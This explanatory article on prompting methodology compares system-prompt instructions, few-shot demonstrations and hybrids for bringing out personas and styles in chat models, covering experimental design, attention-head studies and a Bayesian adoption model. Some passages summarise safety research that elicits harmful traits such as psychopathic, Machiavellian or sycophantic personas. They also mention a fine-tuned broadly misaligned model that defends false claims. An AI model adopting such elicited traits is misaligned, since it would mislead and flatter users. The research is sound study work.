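# Instructions, demonstrations or both: comparing ways to prompt a chat model into a target disposition

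## What is being compared, and why a fair comparison is hard

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Someone who wants a chat model to behave in a particular way, without training it again, can describe the behaviour in instructions, start the conversation with examples for the model to follow, or do both.

A *target disposition* is a persona, writing style or pattern of refusal that someone wants a prompt to bring out across many different questions. An *instruction prompt* is text, usually in the system message, that describes or commands the disposition. A *demonstration* is an example exchange whose reply shows the disposition without naming it. A *k-shot prompt* contains k demonstrations. A *hybrid prompt* combines an instruction with demonstrations of the same disposition.

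People prompted language models with demonstrations before plain instructions worked well. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany, to use an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Early users of GPT-3 therefore showed it a few worked examples. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good replies to them, later made plain commands work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters preferred the tuned InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

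### What the model receives

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. A program sends the model a list of messages, each with a role. The system message usually comes first and holds directions on how to act, user messages hold what the person wrote, and assistant messages hold the replies. A *chat template*, a fixed piece of markup that comes with each model, turns this list into the token sequence. It puts special tokens at the boundaries between messages and, for most models, ends with a marker that opens the next assistant reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that without this final marker a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. It also shows two models fine-tuned from the same base that need different markers, and says that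 using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

An instruction and a demonstration reach the model by the same route, with different markers around them. The instruction normally goes in the system message, and developers train their models to give text at that level priority over what users write, as *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes. Demonstrations normally go in as earlier user and assistant messages, and the template puts the same markers around a reply the experimenter invented as around one the model wrote. Hugging Face's older documentation page, *Templates for Chat Models*, notes that only some models support a system role. With the others, the instruction has to go somewhere else, typically in the first user message.

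### One disposition, prompted three ways

A target disposition can be a small habit of style, such as the model pointing out the weakest part of its own answer. The instruction prompt for this habit could be a single sentence in the system message: "In every answer, point out the part you are least sure of."

To get the same behavior by demonstration, a developer could write two exchanges without stating a rule in either reply. In one, the user asks "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and the assistant replies "About ten minutes. The exact time is uncertain because it depends on the size of the egg." In the other, the user asks "When did the Western Roman Empire fall?" and the assistant replies "In 476, by convention. Historians disagree about whether much ended that year." The hybrid prompt has the sentence in the system message and both exchanges after it.

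To test whether the prompts work, the experimenter asks the model a question that appears in none of them, such as whether a ten-year-old dishwasher is worth repairing. Each version of the prompt is a *condition*. There are four basic conditions, because the instruction and the demonstrations can each be present or absent.

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Neither: the dishwasher question alone | Demonstrations: the egg and Rome exchanges, then the dishwasher question |
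| Instruction | Instruction: the sentence in the system message, then the dishwasher question | Hybrid: the sentence, the two exchanges, then the dishwasher question |

It is easy to leave out the top left cell, since nobody would deploy it. But many chat models already mention doubts of their own accord, and without that cell an experimenter would credit the prompt with a habit that the model had anyway. All four cells together also allow a question that the separate prompts cannot answer, namely whether the two kinds of prompt help or hinder each other. If S stands for the score in a cell, then the instruction adds S(instruction) − S(neither), the demonstrations add S(demonstrations) − S(neither), and the *interaction* is whatever the hybrid adds beyond the sum of those two:

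interaction = S(hybrid) − S(instruction) − S(demonstrations) + S(neither)

A positive value means the combination has a larger effect than expected from its parts, and a negative value means it has a smaller effect. Both are measured on the scale the experimenter chose for S.

The "neither" cell may not be empty, because some chat templates add a system message when the developer supplies none. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces several templates. The default message for Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, gives the model's name and maker and calls it a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1, from Meta, gets a system message with a knowledge cut-off and a date. Qwen3 gets no system message, which *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) confirms for the 4-billion-parameter version. On Qwen2.5, moving from "neither" to "instruction" therefore adds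 the developer's sentence and also removes the default one. A careful experimenter prints and reads the final token sequence for every condition.

Building the baseline from several prompts is one way to avoid this problem. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected their models' default behaviour using four system prompts that told the model to be itself, such as "Respond as yourself", and also with no system prompt.

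### Dispositions and tasks

Much of what researchers know about instructions and demonstrations comes from tasks, which are easier to test than dispositions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, use the example of mapping a country to its capital. A prompt can state the rule or give a few pairs, such as Japan and Tokyo, and then ask about Egypt. Each query has one right answer, so each reply helps show whether the prompt worked. A single reply can't test a disposition this way. If a model expresses doubt when answering a question about a dishwasher, the prompt may have caused it, or the answer may really be uncertain.

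Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make a related distinction between capabilities and propensities, by which they mean systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. More capability always helps. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they model the chance of success on an item as a hill:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

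Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band that the item rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how steep the sides of the curve are, and A scales its peak to 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1, leaving the usual rising curve for a capability. In one of their examples, a model that likes red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. The preference would have to be much stronger to cause that mistake if the blue pot held $200.

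This matters for comparing prompts because the prompt that instills a disposition most strongly may not be the best one. A model that stops four times in a paragraph to admit doubt has certainly adopted the disposition, but most users would not want to use it.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes C(p), the set of system prompts that describe a persona p and ask for it, from X(p), the set of questions that give the model an opportunity to show p. A model with parameters θ (a different use of the letter) has a distribution π_θ(y | x, c) over replies y to a question x under a prompt c. Let c stand for everything that comes before the question, including demonstrations. The *adoption rate* of a condition is then the probability that a reply drawn from this distribution shows p, averaged over the questions in X(p). Experimenters estimate it as the share of replies to held-out questions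 in which a *judge*, a person or another language model with a written rubric, finds the disposition. They should also average over several prompts from C(p), because otherwise the result applies only to one particular wording.

How many questions X(p) needs depends on how varied the situations are in which the disposition can show. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested four traits, among them empathy and impulsiveness, on 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice, with 20 sampled replies to each. Their results support using scenarios rather than questionnaires, because models often endorsed statements such as "think before acting" and then recommended the impulsive option. An experimenter therefore cannot score a prompted disposition by asking the model whether it has one. A persona's self-description can also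 be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave one model the persona of the villain Voldemort by several methods. The model answered "Who are you?" in nearly the same way each time, but its behaviour elsewhere differed considerably between methods.

A disposition depends on the model as well as the prompt. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five system prompts, one neutral and the others utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate, and scored the 25 combinations on value alignment. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%. The split presumably depends on the personas chosen, since more similar prompts would account for less of the variance. Still, the model's share is large enough to make it risky to assume that a result from one model holds for another.

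### Who needs the comparison

Developers who configure products need this comparison most often. They use system prompts to set roles, impose limits and fix formats, and they can change them in minutes. It is less clear whether the prompts do what their writers intend. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers that make claims about system-level instructions and found that the claims diverged and in places contradicted each other. A US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now both treat such text as something to govern. A developer who finds that an instruction does not hold will naturally think of adding examples, but the model has to process them again with every request.

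Social scientists who use models as stand-ins for human participants face a similar choice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares prompts for GPT-4.1 that range from no persona to a full one, then gives the full persona to other models, and finds that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals faithfully. These researchers could also try showing the model a few of a person's actual answers. But measurement is a particular problem for them because they tend to score with questionnaires. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues the claim in its title. The classic example of such an artifact in human testing is acquiescence, the tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of an item's content. A prompt that raised acquiescence would therefore appear to have changed the model's personality.

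Safety researchers deliberately prompt models to show traits, including bad ones, so they can study them. Lu and colleagues had a model write five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. They used the model's internal activations during those replies to map where its usual assistant character lies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) works with four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and elicits each with five pairs of opposed descriptions. It uses 20 questions to find the trait inside the model and a separate 20 to test it. Both projects rely on description. If demonstrations produce the same outward trait by different internal means, a detector built from described traits could miss it. Davidson and colleagues see a similar difficulty for monitoring in their results on tasks.

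The same worry applies to safety tests. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with activation steering, which pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction, over 5,568 judged conditions on four models. The two methods exposed different weaknesses, so a test that used only one could miss a model's main way of failing. The study did not compare instructions with demonstrations, so it gives a reason to check whether they also expose different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be.

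### What a raw difference can mean

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two demonstrations about eggs and Rome bring the adoption rate to 80%, and the one-sentence instruction brings it to 60%. This difference alone would not establish that demonstrations work better than instructions in general.

The demonstrations, however, came to 49 words and the instruction to 12. The demonstrations looked like a conversation already under way, while the instruction was a single line at the top. They also carried different information. From the two replies, a reader would gather that answers should be two sentences long and rather conversational, and might also gather that the doubt always concerns a number or a date. The instruction contains none of that, but it includes the word "every", which no pair of examples can establish. Any one or more of these differences could account for the 20 points,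 and the scores alone don't show which.

This problem hardly comes up in some experiments on prompts. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests how a model's treatment of an error depends on the role the error appears under. It keeps the erroneous text byte-identical in all five conditions and changes only the role markers around it. Nobody can do this with instructions and demonstrations, because turning one into the other means rewriting the text.

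The gap in length is often much wider in published work than in the egg example. *In-Context Alignment* (2023), which tried to make a base model chat using only examples, allowed up to 3,000 tokens of examples and left 1,000 for the reply. Berczi and colleagues compared a two-sentence system prompt with up to 48 examples. An experimenter can pad the shorter prompt with *filler*, text unrelated to the disposition, and can also reduce differences in format.

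Information is harder to equalise. An instruction and a set of demonstrations are *information-matched* if a reader would infer the same disposition from either, but prompts that aim at the same persona can differ widely in the information they give. Kim, Berczi and Ududec placed biographical facts about a single figure in the context as ordinary turns of conversation. Across nine personas and thirteen models, the share of replies given as that figure passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts, even though the questions were unrelated to the facts. A system prompt that names the figure gives the model the identity directly, along with everything the model has learned about the name. When given only the facts, the model has to infer the identity, but it also gets details that the name alone does not supply.

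An experimenter also can't list what a demonstration conveys just by reading it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) prompted a base model with fourteen conversations in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of them showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, but the prompted model also did better on the evaluations of harm. An instruction to be "polite, helpful and accurate" seems to match those conversations, but only an experiment could show whether it would have the same effect.

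How strict the comparison must be depends on the question. A developer with two finished prompts and one model can compare them at their natural lengths and keep the one that scores better at an acceptable cost. To claim that demonstrations as such work better than instructions, an experimenter needs prompts matched as closely as possible in length, format and information, and enough versions of each that the result does not depend on one lucky example.

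## How instructions and demonstrations act on the model

Researchers have offered three accounts of how instructions and demonstrations affect a model. The first is that the model processes them with partly separate machinery. The second is that both are evidence that makes one pattern of behaviour more probable than the rest. The third is that a demonstration may work as an unspoken request to play a part. The accounts are not mutually exclusive, since the first is about parts of the network and the others are about what those parts compute. But they give different reasons to expect a hybrid prompt to help.

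### Partly separate mechanisms

A chat model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer includes *attention heads*, which gather information from earlier positions and add their results to the stream at the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. If instructions and demonstrations worked through the same heads, they would seem to be two ways of doing the same thing.

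Davidson and colleagues looked for such heads with *function vectors*, a technique that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is a list of numbers built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding it to a model's residual stream can get the model to carry out a task, even if the prompt contains nothing about that task.

To extract one from demonstrations, they took ten-shot prompts that the model answered correctly, such as ten countries with their capitals followed by Egypt. They recorded what each head added at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and averaged this over 100 prompts to get the head's typical output for the task, ā. Then they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. A model usually fails on a spoiled prompt p̃. A head matters if putting its typical output back repairs some of the damage:

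CIE(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

CIE stands for *causal indirect effect*. The term f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives the first token of the right answer y after the spoiled prompt, and a := ā means that the experimenter has overwritten the head's output with its average. A CIE of 0.03 for Egypt would mean that changing this single head made "Cairo" three percentage points more likely. Davidson and colleagues averaged the effect over 25 spoiled prompts per task and over tasks, and kept the 20 heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' typical outputs on it:

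v = Σ ā (over the 20 heads)

They changed two things for instructions. First, they had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write candidate instructions from examples of each task, and kept the five that worked best. Second, since an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they spoiled the prompt by replacing the instruction with text that carried no information about the task. Adding the resulting vectors a third of the way up the network raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

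The top-20 lists for instructions and demonstrations shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is more than chance would produce, but most heads on each list are missing from the other. The top 20 heads also account for less of how the model handles instructions than of how it handles demonstrations. In the chat-tuned 8B model, the top heads found with demonstrations had an average effect of about 1.5 percentage points, against 0.7 for those found with instructions, which suggests that the model spreads its handling of instructions over more heads.

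Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs under the other. Accuracy mostly fell less when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded under demonstrations than with the reverse. The heads used for instructions also seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the heads used for demonstrations seem less useful for instructions.

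The experiment closest to a hybrid prompt added both vectors at once. This worked better than either vector alone in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed insertion point was a poor choice. However, adding the *same* vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both, or better, so some of the benefit came from a stronger intervention, regardless of what the second vector contained. Doubling was a weaker substitute when the vectors were inserted at the best layer for each model. Comparisons between prompts have the same ambiguity, because a hybrid may beat its parts only by containing more prompting. The equivalent control is to double the demonstrations, or to repeat the instruction in other words.

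Choosing heads differently gives a very different overlap, even in the same chat-tuned 8B model. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembles. They called a head a *lexical task head* if those words described the task, as "opposite" does for a task about antonyms. Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads on average. Transplanting the heads' average output into a prompt with no task information raised accuracy by a similar amount whether the output came from instructions or demonstrations. Output from a related task did not have the same effect.

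The results are compatible, because a head can carry a description of the task without being one of the twenty that change the answer most. Yang and colleagues also used a lenient threshold, requiring only one matching word among a head's top ten in at least a tenth of the prompts. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance. A reasonable reading is that both kinds of prompt produce partly the same description of the task, but by different routes.

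Yang and colleagues also traced some failures to demonstrations that fit more than one task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts with an ambiguous pair like the missile and North Korea activated the heads for "maker" less and those for "country" more. An instruction is an obvious fix to try, but they did not test one. Ambiguity is a greater danger when demonstrating dispositions, because two short replies that admit doubt also demonstrate brevity.

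If instructions and demonstrations act on the model through partly separate mechanisms, combining them should work better than strengthening either one alone by the same amount. If they acted through exactly the same mechanisms, adding an instruction would only have the same effect as adding a certain number of demonstrations.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks, mostly with answers of a word or two. Davidson and colleagues used about 50 of them, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Function vectors in particular may not carry over to dispositions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted them at various points in the prompt and found that they tended to work only when taken from the colon that cues the answer. A writing style has to last for hundreds of tokens, and no single token cues it. With Google's Gemma 3 models, function vectors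 did not get the model to do the task without examples.

### Belief updating

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, leave the heads aside and model the behaviour. They suppose that a model has picked up many concepts in training, among them personas, and that a prompt changes how much weight each one has in producing the reply. They call this weight the model's belief. Let c be one persona, and c′ everything else the model might do. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of c after a context x:

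p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

That is, the odds before the context, times how much better c accounts for the context than c′ does. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the full model is:

log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log-odds with none. The parameter γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide, and α sets how quickly the value of each additional demonstration falls. The term a·m represents activation steering, where m is the steering strength and a is how strongly the model responds to it. The logistic function converts the log-odds into the probability of a reply that fits the persona, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)).

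The term with N rests on two assumptions. First, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of examples that don't fit it. Every demonstration fits c, so only c′ loses log-likelihood, by the same amount each time, and the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N. Second, they draw on earlier work that found in-context learning slows down as a power of N, so they multiply by N^(−α), which leaves N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, a hundred demonstrations provide ten times as much evidence as one.

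Adoption follows a sigmoid, a curve that starts flat, rises steeply and levels off, because the log-odds climb smoothly and are then converted to probability. Raising the log-odds from −5 to −4 takes the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while an equal step from −0.5 to 0.5 takes it from 38% to 62%. A persona that a chat model hardly ever shows starts with log-odds far below zero, so the first demonstrations appear to do nothing, a few more change most of the replies, and later ones add little. (Strictly, the curve is a sigmoid in N^(1−α), so its later part stretches out when plotted against N.) An experimenter who sees no effect from two demonstrations therefore can't conclude that demonstrations don't work.

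Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, and two kinds of moral nihilist. Each demonstration was a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the persona's yes-or-no answer. Half the statements called for a yes and half for a no, so the model could not score well just by agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues combined up to 128 demonstrations with steering of various strengths. They fitted the formula to the results at some strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted number of demonstrations needed to reach 50% correlated with the observed number at 0.97. The formula did as well on Llama-3.1-70B, although that model began to match a persona after only a few demonstrations.

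These high correlations are weaker evidence that the network carries out Bayesian inference than that the curve is S-shaped and that the effects of steering and demonstrations add in log-odds, because a formula with four free parameters can fit many smooth S-shaped curves. The yes-or-no format also resembles a questionnaire, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found questionnaires to be a poor guide to the advice models give. The sigmoid also appears in freely written replies in the experiments with biographical facts, which reduces this concern.

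Two other papers examine the belief inside the model. Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads grew in number and output as they added demonstrations, and that the number or the output rose with accuracy in 14 of their 17 tasks. They suggest that these heads may be one way a model implements the accumulation in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. If so, belief updating and the sharing of heads would describe the same process at different levels. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proposes a more direct check for personas. The check would express the model's hidden state as a weighted mixture of persona vectors and measure whether the weights shift toward the persona in the context as its statements accumulate. Taking the same measurement after an instruction could show whether the instruction shifts the same weights.

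Bigelow and colleagues did not test written instructions. They moved the starting point by steering, which adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains. The natural extension is to let an instruction add a constant d:

log o = b + d + γN^(1−α)

Adoption then reaches 50% at N* = [−(b + d)/γ]^(1/(1−α)) demonstrations if b + d is below zero. If b + d is above zero, the instruction alone brings adoption above 50%.

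The table below works through an example of this with the invented values b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and d = 2. The last column shows the interaction in percentage points of adoption.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds without instruction | Adoption | Log-odds with instruction | Adoption | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% | – |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% | +28 |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% | +28 |
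| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% | 0 |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% | −9 |

The model needs 16 demonstrations to reach 50% without the instruction, but only 4 with it. The instruction alone reaches only 12%, so an experimenter who tested it that way might well have discarded it.

The interaction is zero in log-odds in every row, since the instruction always adds 2, but in percentage points it ranges from +28 to −9. An experimenter who measured in percentage points would report that the two kinds of prompt reinforce each other if they used 4 demonstrations, and that they interfere if they used 64. Belief updating, in this simple form, predicts that the effects in the hybrid add up in log-odds, however they seem to combine in percentage points.

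The effects of an instruction and examples may not add up in log-odds, because under Bayes' rule pieces of evidence add only if they are independent given the concept. Someone who writes an instruction to admit doubt will naturally choose examples that admit doubt, so the examples are less surprising after the instruction than they would be alone and should count for less. That would make the interaction negative in log-odds too. The interaction could also be positive, if the instruction tells the model which feature of the examples to copy. Even with steering, the sum held only over a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues steered more strongly, the model's answers drifted back toward an even split between yes and no.

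### An implied request to role-play

If a conversation opens with fifteen replies in the voice of a Victorian naturalist, the user presumably wants the sixteenth in the same voice, and a model trained to be helpful can infer this. Models sometimes state their guess about what the user is doing. Given fifteen biographical questions and answers in a single user message, Llama 3.3 70B has replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of a person, and then described what such a person would probably think instead of answering as that person. The format may have encouraged this, because a list of answers inside one message looks like material to analyse. Placing the demonstrations in earlier assistant turns might produce fewer such remarks.

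On this account, demonstrations act as an indirect instruction. Once an explicit instruction has made the request clear, demonstrations should add little to the hybrid beyond details of how to carry it out, such as the length of the replies or the strength of the accent.

The adoption curve can't distinguish role-play from belief updating. If a model assigned a steadily higher probability to the user wanting a narcissist's answers, its replies would follow the same sigmoid. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, "belief" means the weight of a persona in producing the answer, and that weight can be close to 1 without the model treating anything the persona asserts as true. Separating role-play from a deeper change would require evidence of whether the persona's views affect the model's answers outside the role.

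Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such evidence using characters whose beliefs science has since rejected. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures such as Darwin and five were general types from the same eras. They induced each persona with a system prompt, with up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning. With the system prompts, the Llama model always answered in character when asked who it was.

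They then applied a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. For each persona, they compared false claims that the character would have accepted (for Darwin, that an aether transmits light) with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The accepted claims scored higher, by 0.86 on the probe's scale with a system prompt and by 0.46 with 32 biographical answers. This shift was small and left the accepted claims close to the other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

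Two further tests used only the model's replies. In one, Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the false belief. Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the Llama model stood by such claims only 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. It stood by them less often under shallower methods, so the rate was lower still for prompts. The model often withdrew the claim but kept speaking as the character. The tests can detect a deeper effect, since a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

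This evidence favours role-play over the idea that a prompt gives the model the character's view of the world. It applies equally to system prompts and demonstrations, so it gives no reason to think that demonstrating a persona affects the model more deeply than describing one. The formula can still describe how a model selects a character to play.

Truth probes are no use for a writing style or a refusal pattern, since neither asserts facts about the world. An experimenter could instead leave the demonstrations unchanged and add a sentence telling the model that another assistant wrote them and that the user wants ordinary answers. If demonstrations work as a request, this sentence withdraws it, so further demonstrations should barely raise adoption, and γ in the formula would drop toward zero. If demonstrations simply accumulate as evidence, the sentence should lower the starting log-odds,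 as any contrary instruction would, but further demonstrations should still raise them at the old rate. In a more elaborate Bayesian model, the sentence could reduce the weight given to the demonstrations, so the test bears only on the simple formula. The test also needs several values of N, because a lower starting point and a flatter slope can't be distinguished at a single value.

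## Writing the instruction, the demonstrations and the hybrid

A reviewer who names a text's main fault first and gives no praise is a convenient disposition to experiment with. Chat models often open their feedback with a compliment, so adoption should be low without a prompt, and a judge has only two things to check. The instruction prompt can be two sentences in the system message:

> When someone shows you a text, begin your reply with its main fault. Do not praise any part of the text.

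Eight demonstrations go with it. In one, the user writes, "Could you check this notice for our building? 'Residents are kindly reminded that there may be some disruption to the water supply next week.'" The assistant replies, "Nobody who reads this will know when to fill a kettle. Put the day and the hours in the first line." In another, the user writes, "My cover letter starts like this: 'In March I took over a depot that was losing two vans a week to breakdowns, and by June it was losing none.' Is it any good?" The assistant replies, "The reader can't tell what you did to stop the breakdowns."

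The hybrid prompt has the two-sentence instruction in the system message, then the eight exchanges as earlier user and assistant messages, and finally the text for the model to review. The instruction and the exchanges are worded exactly as they are in the conditions that use only one of them. If the hybrid had better wording, an experimenter could not tell whether a difference in results came from the wording or from combining the two methods.

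The opening of the cover letter is deliberately rather good. When a text is bad, a reply without praise is weak evidence of the target disposition, because a generous reviewer might also find nothing to praise. Under Bayes' rule, a demonstration supports a disposition only to the extent that the model would be unlikely to give the same reply by default, so at least some of the eight texts need obvious merits.

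### Wording the instruction

An instruction can name a character, describe the behaviour or list rules. A name is short, but it brings in whatever the model associates with it. "You are a harsh critic" would probably lead the model to state the fault first, but perhaps also to add sarcasm that the demonstrations don't contain.

Naming a persona can also fail outright. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, tried to get Llama-2-7B-chat to adopt 99 personas, with labels such as "machiavellianism", and measured how often it accepted or rejected a statement as the persona would. With no persona prompt, the model matched the persona 65.5% of the time. Telling it to assume the named persona lowered this to 53.9%, while adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%. The model had written the descriptions from the names alone, so spelling out the persona helped even without new information.

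When Sturgeon and colleagues used system prompts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as every character, though its answers scored only 59 out of 100 on average for matching the characters' worldviews. When they used biographical facts instead, it identified as some characters 80% to 100% of the time but never as the more obscure ones. An experiment with only obscure characters would therefore favour the instruction, perhaps just because the model could not work out from the facts who the person was.

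The way a prompt assigns a role also varies. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes a direct form ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person form ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview, in which an interviewer asks which gender the interviewee identifies as and the interviewee answers. The interview belongs with the instructions because it names the persona, even though it looks like a demonstration.

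A list of rules is more explicit than a name or a description, but models are less likely to follow all of it as it grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to avoid and an exact closing sentence, and used a program to check every rule. With 10 rules, the models obeyed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays, depending on the model. With 20 rules the range was 35% to 83%, and with 80 no model did so in more than 2%. A persona sheet of 40 rules might therefore do worse than a few demonstrations because it has so many rules rather than because it is an instruction.

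The layout of the rules mattered less. Markdown, plain lines, prose and a table gave similar results on most models, and none was reliably best. Gemini Flash was an exception. With 80 rules, its compliance rate was 11 percentage points lower for prose than for plain lines, and 15 points lower for a table.

### System message or user message

Eliav also moved the same rules from the system message to the user message. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules obeyed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Two rules may well behave differently from 160, but these results give no reason to assume that either position is generally stronger.

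For the reviewer, putting the instruction in the system message is practical because it then comes first in both the instruction condition and the hybrid. If the instruction were in a user message, the experimenter would have to choose between putting it before the demonstrations and putting it next to the test text, and then keep the same position in both conditions.

### Several wordings, and their opposites

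Chen and colleagues (2025) used several wordings of each instruction in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Their pipeline generates the prompts automatically, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes how it works.

For each trait, the pipeline generates five pairs of opposed instructions and two sets of 20 questions, one for finding the vector and one for evaluating it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses the same design. Pairing every instruction with every question in the first set gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it. The model answers each prompt ten times, which makes 1,000 replies on each side. One judge scores how strongly each reply shows the trait, and another scores whether it is coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte discarded incoherent replies and those that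 didn't follow the instruction, such as a kind answer to an instruction to be evil.

Someone comparing prompts can borrow most of this. The separate questions prevent anyone from tuning a prompt on the questions that will test it. The opposed instructions provide a check on the judge. For the reviewer, the opposite would be "When someone shows you a text, begin your reply with its main strength. Do not criticise any part of the text." If the judge gives similar scores to replies under both instructions, the rubric is at fault. But anyone measuring adoption has to drop the filter, because it discards the failures that an adoption rate counts.

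Paraphrases that look interchangeable may affect the model differently. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations that Chen and colleagues' five instructions for sycophancy produced in Llama-3.2-3B. They had also trained a small set of interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt. From the tenth layer onward, these interventions matched the original prompt's activations more closely than an equivalent instruction did. For the reviewer, a second wording could be "Open with the most serious problem in any text you are given, and leave out compliments." Testing five such versions on the same texts would show how much the adoption rate depends on the phrasing.

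### Writing the demonstrations

Adoption can stay flat for the first few demonstrations and then climb steeply, so testing only one value of k can miss the climb. With the reviewer, an experimenter could test 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, keeping the earlier ones in place as the number grows. Any difference between two and four then comes from the two added examples, not from drawing a different set. The results still depend on which example comes first, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several different series.

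*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) also cites a 2022 finding by Yao Lu and colleagues that reordering the same demonstrations raised or lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15%. For each test text, an experimenter can shuffle the eight reviews and use that order in both the demonstrations condition and the hybrid.

The demonstration replies can come from people, from another model, or from the tested model acting on an instruction. Human reviewers judge faults well, but the model may also copy their habits of punctuation and tone. Replies from another model contain that model's own habits. Replies from the tested model differ least from its normal style, so the disposition stands out more clearly, but they can only show it as well as the instruction brings it out.

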